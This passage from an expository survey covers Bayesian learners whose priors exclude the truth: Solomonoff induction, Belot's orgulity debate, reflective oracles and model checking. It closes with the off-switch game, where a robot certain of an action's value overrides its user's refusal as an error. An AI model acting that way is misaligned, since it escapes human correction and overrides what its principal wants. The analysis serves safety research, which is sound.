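One can build such a prior from any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. The prior gives 1% of its weight to an ordinary mixture of all computable environments and 99% to a copy of that mixture in which all rewards after any departure from the policy are zero. Rewards are scaled so that the total future reward is never more than 1. As long as the agent follows the policy, the two parts of the prior make identical predictions, so their weights stay at 1% and 99%. The expected reward from a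 departure is therefore at most 0.01. If the agent expects more than that from the policy, it will keep following the policy and never learn that a departure would not have ended its rewards.

This prior is contrived, and an agent with a more ordinary one would not behave so strangely. But AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, and Leike and Hutter's construction amounts to a perverse choice of language. Requiring the prior to include every computable environment does not rule out that choice. The slot machine example also shows that milder forms of the problem can arise without a contrived prior.

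Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, is one remedy. It would try machine B in about one round in five at first, and still occasionally after a failure. With the dogmatic prior, it would draw an ordinary environment about one time in a hundred, and the first positive reward after a departure would refute the disaster hypothesis. But if the disaster were real, the agent would lose everything by experimenting. Whether to experiment therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, which the learner must also judge from its prior.

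### Infinitely many parameters

A learner may also fail when it has no control over its data and the hypotheses make different predictions. This can happen if the truth is in the support of the prior but has zero prior probability. Belot reviews David Freedman's 1963 results for independent observations with fixed but unknown chances. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, the posterior concentrates around the true chances exactly when they are in the support. With infinitely many possible outcomes, being in the support is necessary but not sufficient. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses, there is a prior that has the first in its support but whose posterior concentrates around the second when the first is true.

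A counting experiment shows how this is possible. An experimenter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, records the number of tosses, and repeats this endlessly. The count is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on without limit. A learner gives half its prior weight to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads only 25% of the time. It spreads the other half over hypotheses that the coin is fair but the experimenter records any count above some cap k as k. The weight on a cap of k is proportional to e^(−4ᵏ), which shrinks extremely fast as k grows.

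The truth, a fair coin with no cap, is in the support. A cap of 20 changes the record only about once in a million counts, and higher caps change it even less often, so the prior puts weight arbitrarily close to the truth. But every cap is false, and a count above it will eventually rule it out. After 1,000 counts the longest is typically about 10 or 11, so only caps of about 10 or more remain possible. The evidence favours each of these over the 25% coin by a factor of about e²⁸⁸, but their combined prior weight is around e^(−1,000,000). The learner therefore becomes practically certain of the 25% coin. More data strengthen this conclusion, because longer counts rule out more caps, and the prior weight of those that remain shrinks faster than the evidence for a fair coin grows.

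Lorraine Schwartz's *On Bayes Procedures* (1965) gives a condition that prevents this. The prior must put positive weight within every positive distance of the truth, measured by KL divergence. The counting prior does not meet this condition. Every capped hypothesis gives probability zero to something that can happen, so its divergence from the truth is infinite. The closest hypothesis with any prior weight is the 25% coin, which is 0.288 nats away. If the learner moved a millionth of its prior to uncapped coins, spread evenly over all biases, the condition would hold and the learner would recover.

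Schwartz's condition works because prior weight near the truth limits a learner's loss, as it did for the uniform prior over a coin's bias. If hypotheses within ε nats of the truth have total weight W, the learner's probability for n observations is roughly at least We^(−εn) times the true one. If some statistical test can also separate the truth from the hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood, with error probabilities that shrink exponentially, then the contribution of those hypotheses shrinks like e^(−cn) relative to the true probability, for some positive c. Schwartz's condition makes W positive for every positive ε, so one can choose ε smaller than c, and the posterior weight outside the neighbourhood then shrinks to zero.

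Even a prior that statisticians use in practice can break the condition, as Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986). Their learner estimates a quantity from measurements whose errors follow an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. Its prior for that distribution is based on a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over probability distributions. The support can include every symmetric distribution, but each distribution that the process generates puts all its probability on a countable set of exact values. A smooth error distribution is therefore infinitely far from all of them in KL divergence.

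Suppose the true quantity is 0, and the measurements cluster tightly around 3 and −3 in equal proportions. The learner's prior is centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The learner's estimate could reflect the actual shape of the error distribution only if some errors repeated exactly, and continuous measurements do not repeat. So in the long run, the learner estimates the quantity as if it knew that the errors followed a Cauchy curve.

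If that curve is centred at c, its height at x is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − c)²). For one measurement at 3 and one at −3, the product of the heights is proportional to 1/100 when c is 0 and to 1/36 when c is √8 (about 2.83). Every such pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 2.83 over the truth by about 2.8. The value −2.83 fits the data equally well, so the learner swings between two wrong answers, like the learner in Berk's example of a tie. While this learner favours 2.83, it assumes that the errors are symmetric around that value, so it expects a quarter of future measurements to fall near 8.7, although no measurement has fallen there.

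Learning with infinitely many parameters can still succeed despite this kind of inconsistency. Belot notes that some priors converge to the truth under every hypothesis in Freedman's problem. But a statistician has to choose such a prior deliberately, because checking that a prior excludes no hypothesis is not enough to ensure convergence.

### Belot's charge of immodesty

The learner in the counting experiment gives the true hypothesis probability zero, so at the outset it is certain that it will not be misled. Freedman proved that every learner in his setting has this certainty, because the hypotheses under which it would fail to converge always have total prior probability zero. A similar theorem covers questions about the data stream itself. Stewart and Nielsen write in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* that coherence requires a learner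 to give probability 1 to converging to the truth about any event that the observations determine.

Defenders of Bayesianism had treated this theorem as reassuring. Clark Glymour and John Earman objected that it describes only what Bayesians believe will happen to them. Belot went further and argued that the theorem counts against Bayesianism, because it means a Bayesian learner must be certain of success even on problems where failure is typical. He called this certainty orgulity, an old word for pride.

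A learner watches coin tosses and wants to know whether they will eventually be tails forever. It gives probability one half to the coin being fair throughout. It divides the other half among hypotheses in which the coin is fair for the first n tosses and then lands only tails. Each n from zero upwards gets 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of that half. After a head on toss m, the learner's odds that the tosses will eventually be tails forever are 1 to 2ᵐ. A run of m + 1 tails then raises the odds to about 4 to 3.

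Now suppose heads appear on tosses 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, with each run of tails a little more than twice as long as the last. Before each head after the first, the learner thinks it more likely than not that the heads have ended, and the next head proves it wrong. This goes on forever. Belot calls such a stream a flummoxer. The learner is certain it will never meet one, because a fair coin almost surely does not produce such long runs of tails again and again.

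Belot's claim that these streams are typical uses a topological notion of size, which can be explained with a game. Two players build a stream by taking turns adding a finite block of tosses. A set of streams is typical if the second player can force the finished stream into it, whatever the first player does. Here the second player only has to add, on each turn, enough tails to push the learner's probability above one half, followed by a head. The set of flummoxers is therefore typical, but the learner gives it probability zero.

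This result covers every prior that is open-minded about the question, meaning that no finite set of data could permanently settle the learner's answer. Belot also proves that every prior, open-minded or not, fails on infinitely many streams. If the prior is changed to give some of these streams positive weight, it fails on others. He grants that every other method of answering such questions faces the same difficulty. But he objects that a person could reasonably adopt a method while thinking it might fail, whereas a Bayesian cannot coherently think this about their own prior.

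A Bayesian might respond by ruling out open-minded priors, but Belot's weather-forecasting example in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* applies to all priors. The example separates the days on which a forecaster gives snow a probability of at least one half from the other days. In each group, the average forecast should match the frequency of snow in the long run. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain of passing this test, but each one fails it on a typical stream. This result strengthens an earlier one by Mark Schervish.

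### Replies to Belot

Cisewski and colleagues reply that topological typicality is a bad guide to what a modest person should believe. The second player in the game could also add heads until their proportion exceeds 99%, then tails until it falls below 1%, and get closer to 100% and 0% on later turns. In a typical stream, therefore, the proportion of heads swings forever between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. Someone who gave probability zero to every atypical set would be certain of this before seeing any tosses, and no evidence could change their mind. That person would meet the topological standard for modesty, while the fair-coin model fails it, as does any prior on which the order of the tosses does not matter.

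Huttegger adds that a prior that is open-minded about one question must be closed-minded about some other. To be open-minded about every set of streams, it would need to give each single stream positive probability, which is impossible. Being closed-minded can also be reasonable. Suppose a learner spreads its prior over all the rational-valued biases of a coin, including 0 and 1. Once it has seen one head and one tail, it is certain that the tosses will not become constant. This certainty follows from its assumption that the tosses are independent with a fixed bias, and is not arrogant.

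In his main reply, Huttegger points out that if the prior gives positive probability to every finite opening, each opening belongs both to streams on which the learner succeeds and to streams on which it fails. The learner could therefore never determine from a finite investigation which kind of stream it was seeing. He proposes to drop distinctions that finite evidence cannot support, using a framework of Andrey Kolmogorov's in which two events count as the same if they differ only by an event of probability zero. In this framework the failure set disappears, and convergence holds without exception.

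This is less convincing than the first two points. The framework removes the failure set because the learner's own prior gives it probability zero, and Belot's question was whether the prior should do so. Finite data can also show the learner repeatedly changing its mind in the flummoxing stream, even though they can't show that the changes will never end. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) accepts that standard probability theory cannot adequately represent the idea that some hypotheses lie forever beyond finite investigation, and he proposes a nonstandard framework instead.

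In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) challenges the assumption of countable additivity. His learner considers two hypotheses about a coin. Under the first, it lands heads 90% of the time up to some date and 10% afterwards. Under the second, the rates are reversed. The learner is certain that the change will come but, as in Pomatto and colleagues' example, gives each date probability zero. If the long-run rate is 10%, the data will eventually show about 10% heads. The learner will take this for the early phase of the second hypothesis and become confident that the long-run rate is 90%. Elga concludes that such a learner can expect to fail, so coherence does not force Bayesians to be immodest.

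Cisewski and colleagues dispute this reading of the example. The learner always believes that the change is still to come, so it always expects its current confidence to be justified. They agree that other finitely additive priors allow for failure. For instance, if the coin is fair before the change under both hypotheses, the learner's probabilities stay at 50% forever, and it knows this in advance. They do not regard this as modesty, because the learner has adopted a prior that prevents it from learning.

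Nielsen and Stewart extended Elga's approach in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. Gong et al. object in *Deceptive Credences* that both sets of proposed priors support deception, in which a learner's probabilities approach certainty in a false hypothesis. Admitting the possibility of failure in this way seems worse than the overconfidence it was meant to correct.

The replies to Belot are more successful against his use of topology than against his complaint about certainty. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) reports that most of his critics largely accept his norm of open-mindedness and attack his other assumptions. Whether convergence to the truth is topologically typical depends on the question. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems for which it is typical, but also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for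 which it is not.

Removing the words "almost surely" would require a very strong assumption. Nielsen shows that a learner's probabilities are guaranteed to converge only if the prior probabilities of what it learns stay above some fixed positive number. For an endless series of tosses, this means that the actual infinite sequence must have positive prior probability (a grain of truth). A learner can give positive probability to at most countably many such sequences.

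The failures in this section require different remedies from an excluded truth:

| Problem | Symptom | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| The prior excludes the truth | Forecasts usually stay wrong, and the total loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of observations | Add the missing hypothesis |
| Hypotheses predict the same observations | Forecasts are accurate, but the odds between the hypotheses stop changing | Collect a different kind of evidence |
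| The learner avoids the informative action | Forecasts are accurate for the actions it takes, and its beliefs about the others never change | Experiment, if the worst outcome is tolerable |
| The truth is in the support, but no weight is close to it in KL divergence | The posterior favours false hypotheses, although the prior has weight near the truth by other measures | Choose a prior that meets Schwartz's condition |
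| The actual stream belongs to an event that the learner gives probability zero | Beliefs about the infinite future keep reversing or settle on a false answer | No prior works for every stream; another prior fails on different ones |

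## How an omitted hypothesis can be included or added

A learner can include the true hypothesis from the start, by using a prior wide enough to cover every hypothesis it might need, or add it later, by enlarging its hypothesis space when its forecasts go wrong. Mathematicians have developed the first approach surprisingly far, but no computer can follow it exactly. Scientists use the second, which involves steps that Bayes' rule does not describe.

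### A prior over every computable hypothesis

No prior can give positive weight to all of the uncountably many streams, but there are only countably many computer programs. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers everything a program can predict. A probability measure is computable if some program can calculate the probability of any finite opening of the stream as precisely as one likes. A coin with a bias of 7/10 defines such a measure, and so do strict alternation of heads and tails, the binary digits of pi, and a weather simulation with random shocks. Solomonoff's mixture adds them all up:

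M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

Here x is an initial part of the stream, the sum runs over every computable measure μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. The weights add up to at most one if no program is the beginning of another. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives a closely related definition, in which a universal computer runs a program generated by random coin flips, and M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The flips produce a particular 20-bit program with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, so short programs get most of the weight.

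If the true process is computable, it has positive weight in the mixture, which gives the learner a grain of truth. The mixture therefore merges strongly with every computable measure, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes, and its total expected forecasting loss is at most K(μ) × ln 2. For a process with a 100-bit program, that bound is 69 nats over the infinite future. If such a program generates a deterministic sequence, a learner that always guesses the likelier outcome makes at most 100 mistakes. The mixture predicts the alternating stream that defeats the uniform learner with little total loss, because the stream's program is very short. The mixture also contains Laplace's rule of succession, so even for a coin whose bias no program can calculate, the mixture's total loss exceeds the uniform learner's by at most a constant.

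Program lengths depend on the programming language, but a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, switching languages raises the bound on the loss by at most about 6,900 nats. This increase doesn't matter in the long run, but it matters a great deal when data are limited.

The mixture omits nothing only if nature is computable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the computable measures include essentially any conceivable natural environment, since every physical system we know of follows precise rules that a program could carry out. Sterkenburg (2026) replies in *Solomonoff induction* that this is still an inductive assumption and is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarks that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions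 as statisticians are."

A weaker claim for the mixture does not require nature to be computable. Sterkenburg treats each computable measure as a rival forecaster. On every data stream, the mixture's accumulated log loss exceeds that of a rival with weight w by at most ln(1/w). If nature follows no program, the mixture may forecast badly, but no rival program will beat it by more than this constant. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) develops a similar defence, proving that a forecaster can do better than such a mixture only by building in information about the particular data in advance. This argument seems better than the appeal to physics because it only requires the competitors to be programs, though it would be stronger if the mixture, which is not a program, were one too.

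### Why no program can calculate the mixture

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic that also applies here. It uses the construction that defeated the uniform learner, a stream that always takes the outcome to which the learner gives the lower probability. If a program can calculate the learner's forecasts, a slightly longer program can generate this stream, so the stream is computable. Every computable learner therefore fails on some computable stream. Solomonoff's mixture fails on none, so it is not computable. Its hypothesis space contains only computable measures, so the mixture lies outside that space.

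No program can produce a list of hypotheses that contains all the computable measures and nothing else. It would have to determine which programs always produce an answer, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Leonid Levin's remedy was to include programs that may never answer. Such a program can leave some probability unassigned, so its probabilities for heads and tails may add up to less than one. A computer can list this larger set of hypotheses, and a weighted mixture of them is itself on the list.

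Even so, its forecasts are not computable in general. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a program can in general only approach them in the limit, producing better and better guesses with no way to determine how good the current one is. A stronger computer would not remove the problem. A machine that could solve Turing's halting problem could calculate these forecasts, but it would also make a larger class of hypotheses available, and it could not calculate the forecasts of the best mixture over that class.

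In practice, a learner has to use a computable approximation to a universal prior. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this undermines the usual reason for thinking that the choice of language doesn't matter, which is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. Computable approximations do not always converge, so defenders can't rely on convergence while also answering the problem of uncomputability by appealing to approximations.

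### Learners who model one another

When a learner lies outside its own hypothesis space, its prior may also exclude other learners like it. For example, two Solomonoff learners playing a game against each other may each behave in a way that no program can reproduce. Neither prior then includes the other player, because each covers only opponents simpler than the learner itself.

Kalai and Lehrer encountered the general form of this problem in 1993. They considered players of an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs, see every move, and start with beliefs about one another's strategies. Each player maximizes expected payoff, giving less weight to later payoffs. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the players learn to predict the course of play. Kalai and Lehrer proved that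 the players then eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

The condition is hard to meet because the others choose their strategies in the same way. It requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large and natural class of this kind.

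Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, discuss an example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed date or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes the strategy with no date, which cooperates as long as the other player does. A player who believes that the opponent uses some strategy in the class does best with a strategy that is also in the class, which is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and then defect for good.

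This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. After a round in which both players have defected, a patient player may now do better by cooperating once, to find out whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will return to cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class does this. We could add a strategy that does, but the best response to the new class might again lie outside it.

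John Nachbar proved in 1997 that for many games the difficulty is unavoidable under conditions that look reasonable. Matching pennies illustrates his argument, which is Putnam's diagonal argument with an opponent in place of nature. Two players each show heads or tails, and the Matcher wins if the coins agree, while the Mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose the Matcher follows a deterministic strategy that is optimal given his prior. A Mismatcher could work out what this strategy will do after every history and show the opposite side. If the Matcher's prior covers strategies about as complicated as his own, it covers the Mismatcher's strategy, so he should learn to predict it. He would then match it, which contradicts how it was constructed.

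Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state the conditions that cannot all hold in games of this kind:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomized strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
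- Each player always has a nearly optimal response within the class.

### Reflective oracles

The solution should give up the third condition. If the Matcher chooses by tossing a fair coin, no opponent can exploit him, however well it models him. But a Bayesian player has a reason to randomize only if both actions look exactly equally good, so the solution needs a way to produce such ties.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical machine that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. It answers questions of the form "Given this history, does this program output 1 with probability above p?" It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. The program may itself consult the oracle.

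The oracle can avoid paradox by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and random answers are acceptable in that case.

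With access to the oracle, a program can calculate an optimal strategy. For a choice between two actions with expected values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2. This probability is above one half exactly when the first action is better. The player asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half and takes the first action if the answer is yes. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal.

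The oracle also assigns the probability that non-halping programs leave unassigned, so every program defines a complete set of forecasts. A computer can list these hypotheses, and a program with access to the oracle can calculate a mixture that gives weight to all of them. Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, this one both belongs to its own hypothesis space and has computable forecasts, given the oracle. The resulting class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the optimal responses to beliefs about the class.

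Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, write that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing construction and show that, in a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs of this kind come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, a grain of truth does not guarantee this, because the players may have dogmatic priors. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, where one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. The second player wins only one round in three but never tries anything else, because its prior leads it to expect disaster from any departure. Players who use Thompson sampling do converge to approximate equilibrium.

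There are good reasons to doubt that this solution describes real learners. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if payoffs are changed by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution, exact ties almost never occur. Rational players then don't randomize, and they fail to learn to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties. The reply is correct, but it shows how heavily the solution depends on the oracle.

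The players must also share the same oracle, so that their guesses about one another are consistent. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They think the assumption is more sensible for an agent that predicts its own behaviour, and suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies self-predicting agents, which treat themselves as part of the universe they predict. If their priors contain a grain of truth about that universe, the agents come to predict themselves and one another consistently.

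Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, so a program can approximate one, but again with no way to tell how close the approximation is. This helps explain why Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still describe the grain-of-truth problem as open, despite "some recent progress using reflective oracles". The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as a solution. A class that meets the formal requirements now exists, but nobody has shown how learners with ordinary computers and no common oracle could use it.

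### How a posterior can hide the gap

A real learner therefore starts with a limited hypothesis space and needs some way to notice when it is too small. It can't tell this from its posterior probabilities. As Berk's theorem predicts, a learner that considers only whether a coin lands heads 50% or 20% of the time becomes almost certain that the coin is fair if it sees 70 heads in 100 tosses. But a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in 100 tosses only about 4 times in 100,000.

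Bayes' rule divides by P(tosses), the total probability that the learner gave to the tosses it saw. The posterior therefore only compares the hypotheses with one another, and doesn't show whether all of them fit the tosses poorly.

In 1980, the statistician George Box proposed using the quantity that this division removes, the probability of the observed data under the whole model, including the prior, to check the model. One then calculates how often the model would produce data at least as improbable. For the number of heads in this example, that is about 3 times in 100,000, so either something very unusual has happened or the model is wrong.

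Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a related method in 2013. A statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many new data sets, and compares them with the real one. Here, nearly every simulated set would come from a fair coin, and only about 4 in 100,000 would have as many heads as the real tosses. Gelman and Shalizi argued that statisticians discover that their models are wrong through checks like this one, not by calculating posterior probabilities for models. In their view, Bayesian statistics at its best works by deducing consequences from a model and testing them, with conditioning used only for inference within the model.

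Such a check goes beyond conditioning. It depends on data that did not occur, such as 75 heads, while the posterior depends only on the probabilities of the tosses that did occur. It also produces no new probabilities, since a bad result cannot raise the probability of "neither of these coins", which is not in the learner's hypothesis space. If the learner responds by giving some weight to a 70% coin, it replaces one prior with another. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies to the new prior, which has a grain of truth if the coin lands heads 70% of the time.

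A strict Bayesian can object that improbable data alone are not evidence against a model. Under a fair coin, every sequence of 100 tosses has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, and one of them has to occur. Seventy heads look suspicious only because a biased coin would explain them. The objection is right that the choice of what to check reflects a rough idea of the alternatives. If the tosses had alternated perfectly between heads and tails, there would have been 50 heads, and counting heads would have revealed nothing wrong. Someone who thought to count the switches between heads and tails would have rejected the fair coin immediately. But a rough idea is much easier to form than a hypothesis with definite probabilities, so checking can show that something is missing before anyone knows what it is.

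A correct model can also fail a check. If it has a 1% chance of failing each of 100 independent checks, it has a 63% chance of failing at least one. A failed check is therefore a reason to look for a better hypothesis, but the model can stay in use if nobody finds one.

### Giving a new hypothesis its weight

A reasoner can prepare for a missing hypothesis by reserving some probability for "none of the above" from the start. But this catch-all hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so Bayes' rule cannot update it. If "none of the above" is true, the probability of 70 heads could be almost anything.

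Once the catch-all makes specific predictions, it is an ordinary hypothesis with gaps of its own. Suppose the learner gives it a probability of 1%, splits the rest equally between the 50% coin and the 20% coin, and takes "something else" to mean a coin with an unknown bias, uniform between 0 and 1. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of the catch-all rises to about 90%, as it should. But after 100 perfectly alternating tosses, it falls to about 0.25%, and the learner is nearly certain that the coin is fair. Like the uniform learner, the catch-all leaves out patterns in the order of the tosses, so it loses probability even when the tosses clearly follow such a pattern.

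Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism (2016) leaves the catch-all's predictions undefined, so the learner can give probabilities for the stated hypotheses only by assuming that one of them is true. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, the learner gives it part of the catch-all's prior probability and works out how well it would have predicted the old data. For example, if the catch-all has 1%, the learner might give half of that to a 70% coin. The 100 tosses favour this coin over a fair one by a factor of about 3,700, so its probability is about 97%, assuming that one of the three coins is the right one.

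This procedure lets the learner use old evidence to assess the new hypothesis, which is reasonable, but it needs a safeguard because some hypotheses fit the data only because the data suggested them. For example, "The tosses were bound to come out exactly as they did" gives the observed sequence a probability of one, which is 2¹⁰⁰ times what a fair coin gives it. With a prior of half a percent, this hypothesis would end up with a higher posterior probability than any serious competitor. The learner has to give it the weight it would have had before the tosses, when it was one of 2¹⁰⁰ such hypotheses. Solomonoff's weights do this automatically, since a program that outputs 100 patternless tosses must be about 100 bits long.

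Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's reverse Bayesianism (2013) concerns the hypotheses the learner already had. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states their condition as

P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

for any two events E and F that the learner could already describe, where P₀ is its probability before it became aware of something new and P₁ is its probability afterwards. A learner that gives a fair coin 2/3 and a 20% coin 1/3, and then decides to give a 70% coin 10%, would move to 60%, 30% and 10%. The 10% itself does not come from the rule. In the original version, the learner also had no beliefs about whether it would become aware of anything new. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø added such beliefs in later work.

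Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that awareness of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose a passenger thinks that a late train is equally likely to have met a signal failure or a shortage of staff. She then realizes for the first time that weather can affect trains. She has known all morning that there is a storm, and storms damage signals but do not keep many drivers at home. She should now think a signal failure more likely than a staff shortage, although she has observed nothing new. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, make a similar point about a mathematician who first hears of the Riemann hypothesis. He may change his beliefs about what else is true without learning whether the hypothesis is true.

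A defender of the rule could divide the passenger's change of mind into two steps. She first adds weather to the possibilities she considers, keeping the old ratio, and then conditions on the storm. *Unforeseen Evidence* separates the growth of awareness from ordinary updating in this way. The division saves the rule but removes most of its content, because the passenger knew about the storm all along and so never held the beliefs that the first step describes. The rule still seems right as a default for cases like the coin, where the new hypothesis has no bearing on the old ones.

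A catch-all can reserve probability for a 70% coin, reverse Bayesianism can make room for it, and a failed check can show that the learner needs something like it, but none of these methods produces the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Solomonoff's mixture avoids the problem only because it already contains every program. A computer could test programs against the data in order of length, but by Putnam's argument, any learner that a computer can run will fail on some computable stream. In practice, the new hypothesis has to come from a person, from a search through a limited set of candidates, or perhaps from a capable AI that examines its own mistakes.

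### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A learner may not need a complete description of the truth if it can learn the part that matters. Suppose that every second toss repeats the one before it, while the other tosses follow no pattern that a program could capture, so no computable measure describes the stream. Kusum reports an earlier finding that Solomonoff's mixture, in its usual form with defective hypotheses, can fail to learn this rule. The mixture built with a reflective oracle does learn it. Kusum proves this with a comparison hypothesis that follows the rule on every second toss and copies the mixture's own forecasts on the rest. This hypothesis is still in the hypothesis space, so it has positive weight, and the mixture's total log loss can exceed the hypothesis's by only a bounded amount. If the hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, the mixture's total log loss on the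 repeated tosses is at most 69 nats, whatever the other tosses are.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor introduced in 2020, uses such partial descriptions as its basic hypotheses. In simple cases, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the learner judges an action by its expected value under the worst distribution in the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives the example of drawing from an urn. If the chance of a red ball is somewhere between 30% and 60%, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $30, and one that pays $100 on any other colour is worth $40. The truth then only has to agree with one of the learner's partial hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a class of repeated choices in which each hypothesis places linear constraints on the average outcomes. Its total shortfall after T rounds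 grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. They measure the shortfall against what someone who knew the true partial hypothesis could guarantee in the worst case, which may be much less than the best possible result. They also show that several small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so these versions probably have no efficient algorithm. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this type for simple one-step decisions and found that it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. Partial hypotheses can still be false, and a learner whose sets all exclude the truth has no guarantee. Larger sets reduce this risk but weaken the learner's guarantees, and a set that contained every possible process would always include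 the truth but give no guidance.

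## AI learners whose prior omits the true goal or task

An AI system that learns its goal from people has hypotheses about what they want, but the true one may not be among them. Several researchers have built this omission into models of goal learning to see whether the system still accepts correction. Others have trained neural networks on a limited set of tasks and tested them on tasks outside the set.

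### The off-switch game

An AI with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop its overseers from switching it off, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different design, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot ends up off, the utility is zero.

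*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely for the booking's utility to Alice, so it assigns a 60% chance that she would like the hotel (average utility 30) and a 40% chance that she would dislike it (average utility −20).

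| Rob's choice | Alice would like the hotel (60%) | Alice would dislike it (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Ask, and let Alice refuse | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth 8 more than booking because Alice prevents the bad bookings, which would lose 20 in 40% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person allows an action exactly when its utility is not negative, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better if the robot gives positive probability to both good and bad outcomes of the action.

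The second part of the theorem fails if the robot's prior excludes the possibility of harm. Suppose Rob is certain that the booking is worth 30. If Alice never makes mistakes, Rob expects 30 whether it asks or not. But if Rob thinks she would wrongly refuse one time in a hundred, asking is worth only 29.7, so Rob books without asking. Alice may hate the hotel, but Rob would interpret her refusal as a mistake.

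People do make mistakes, and sometimes a robot should not defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. To study the trade-off, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's utility is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

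Δ = σ²r − |μ|c

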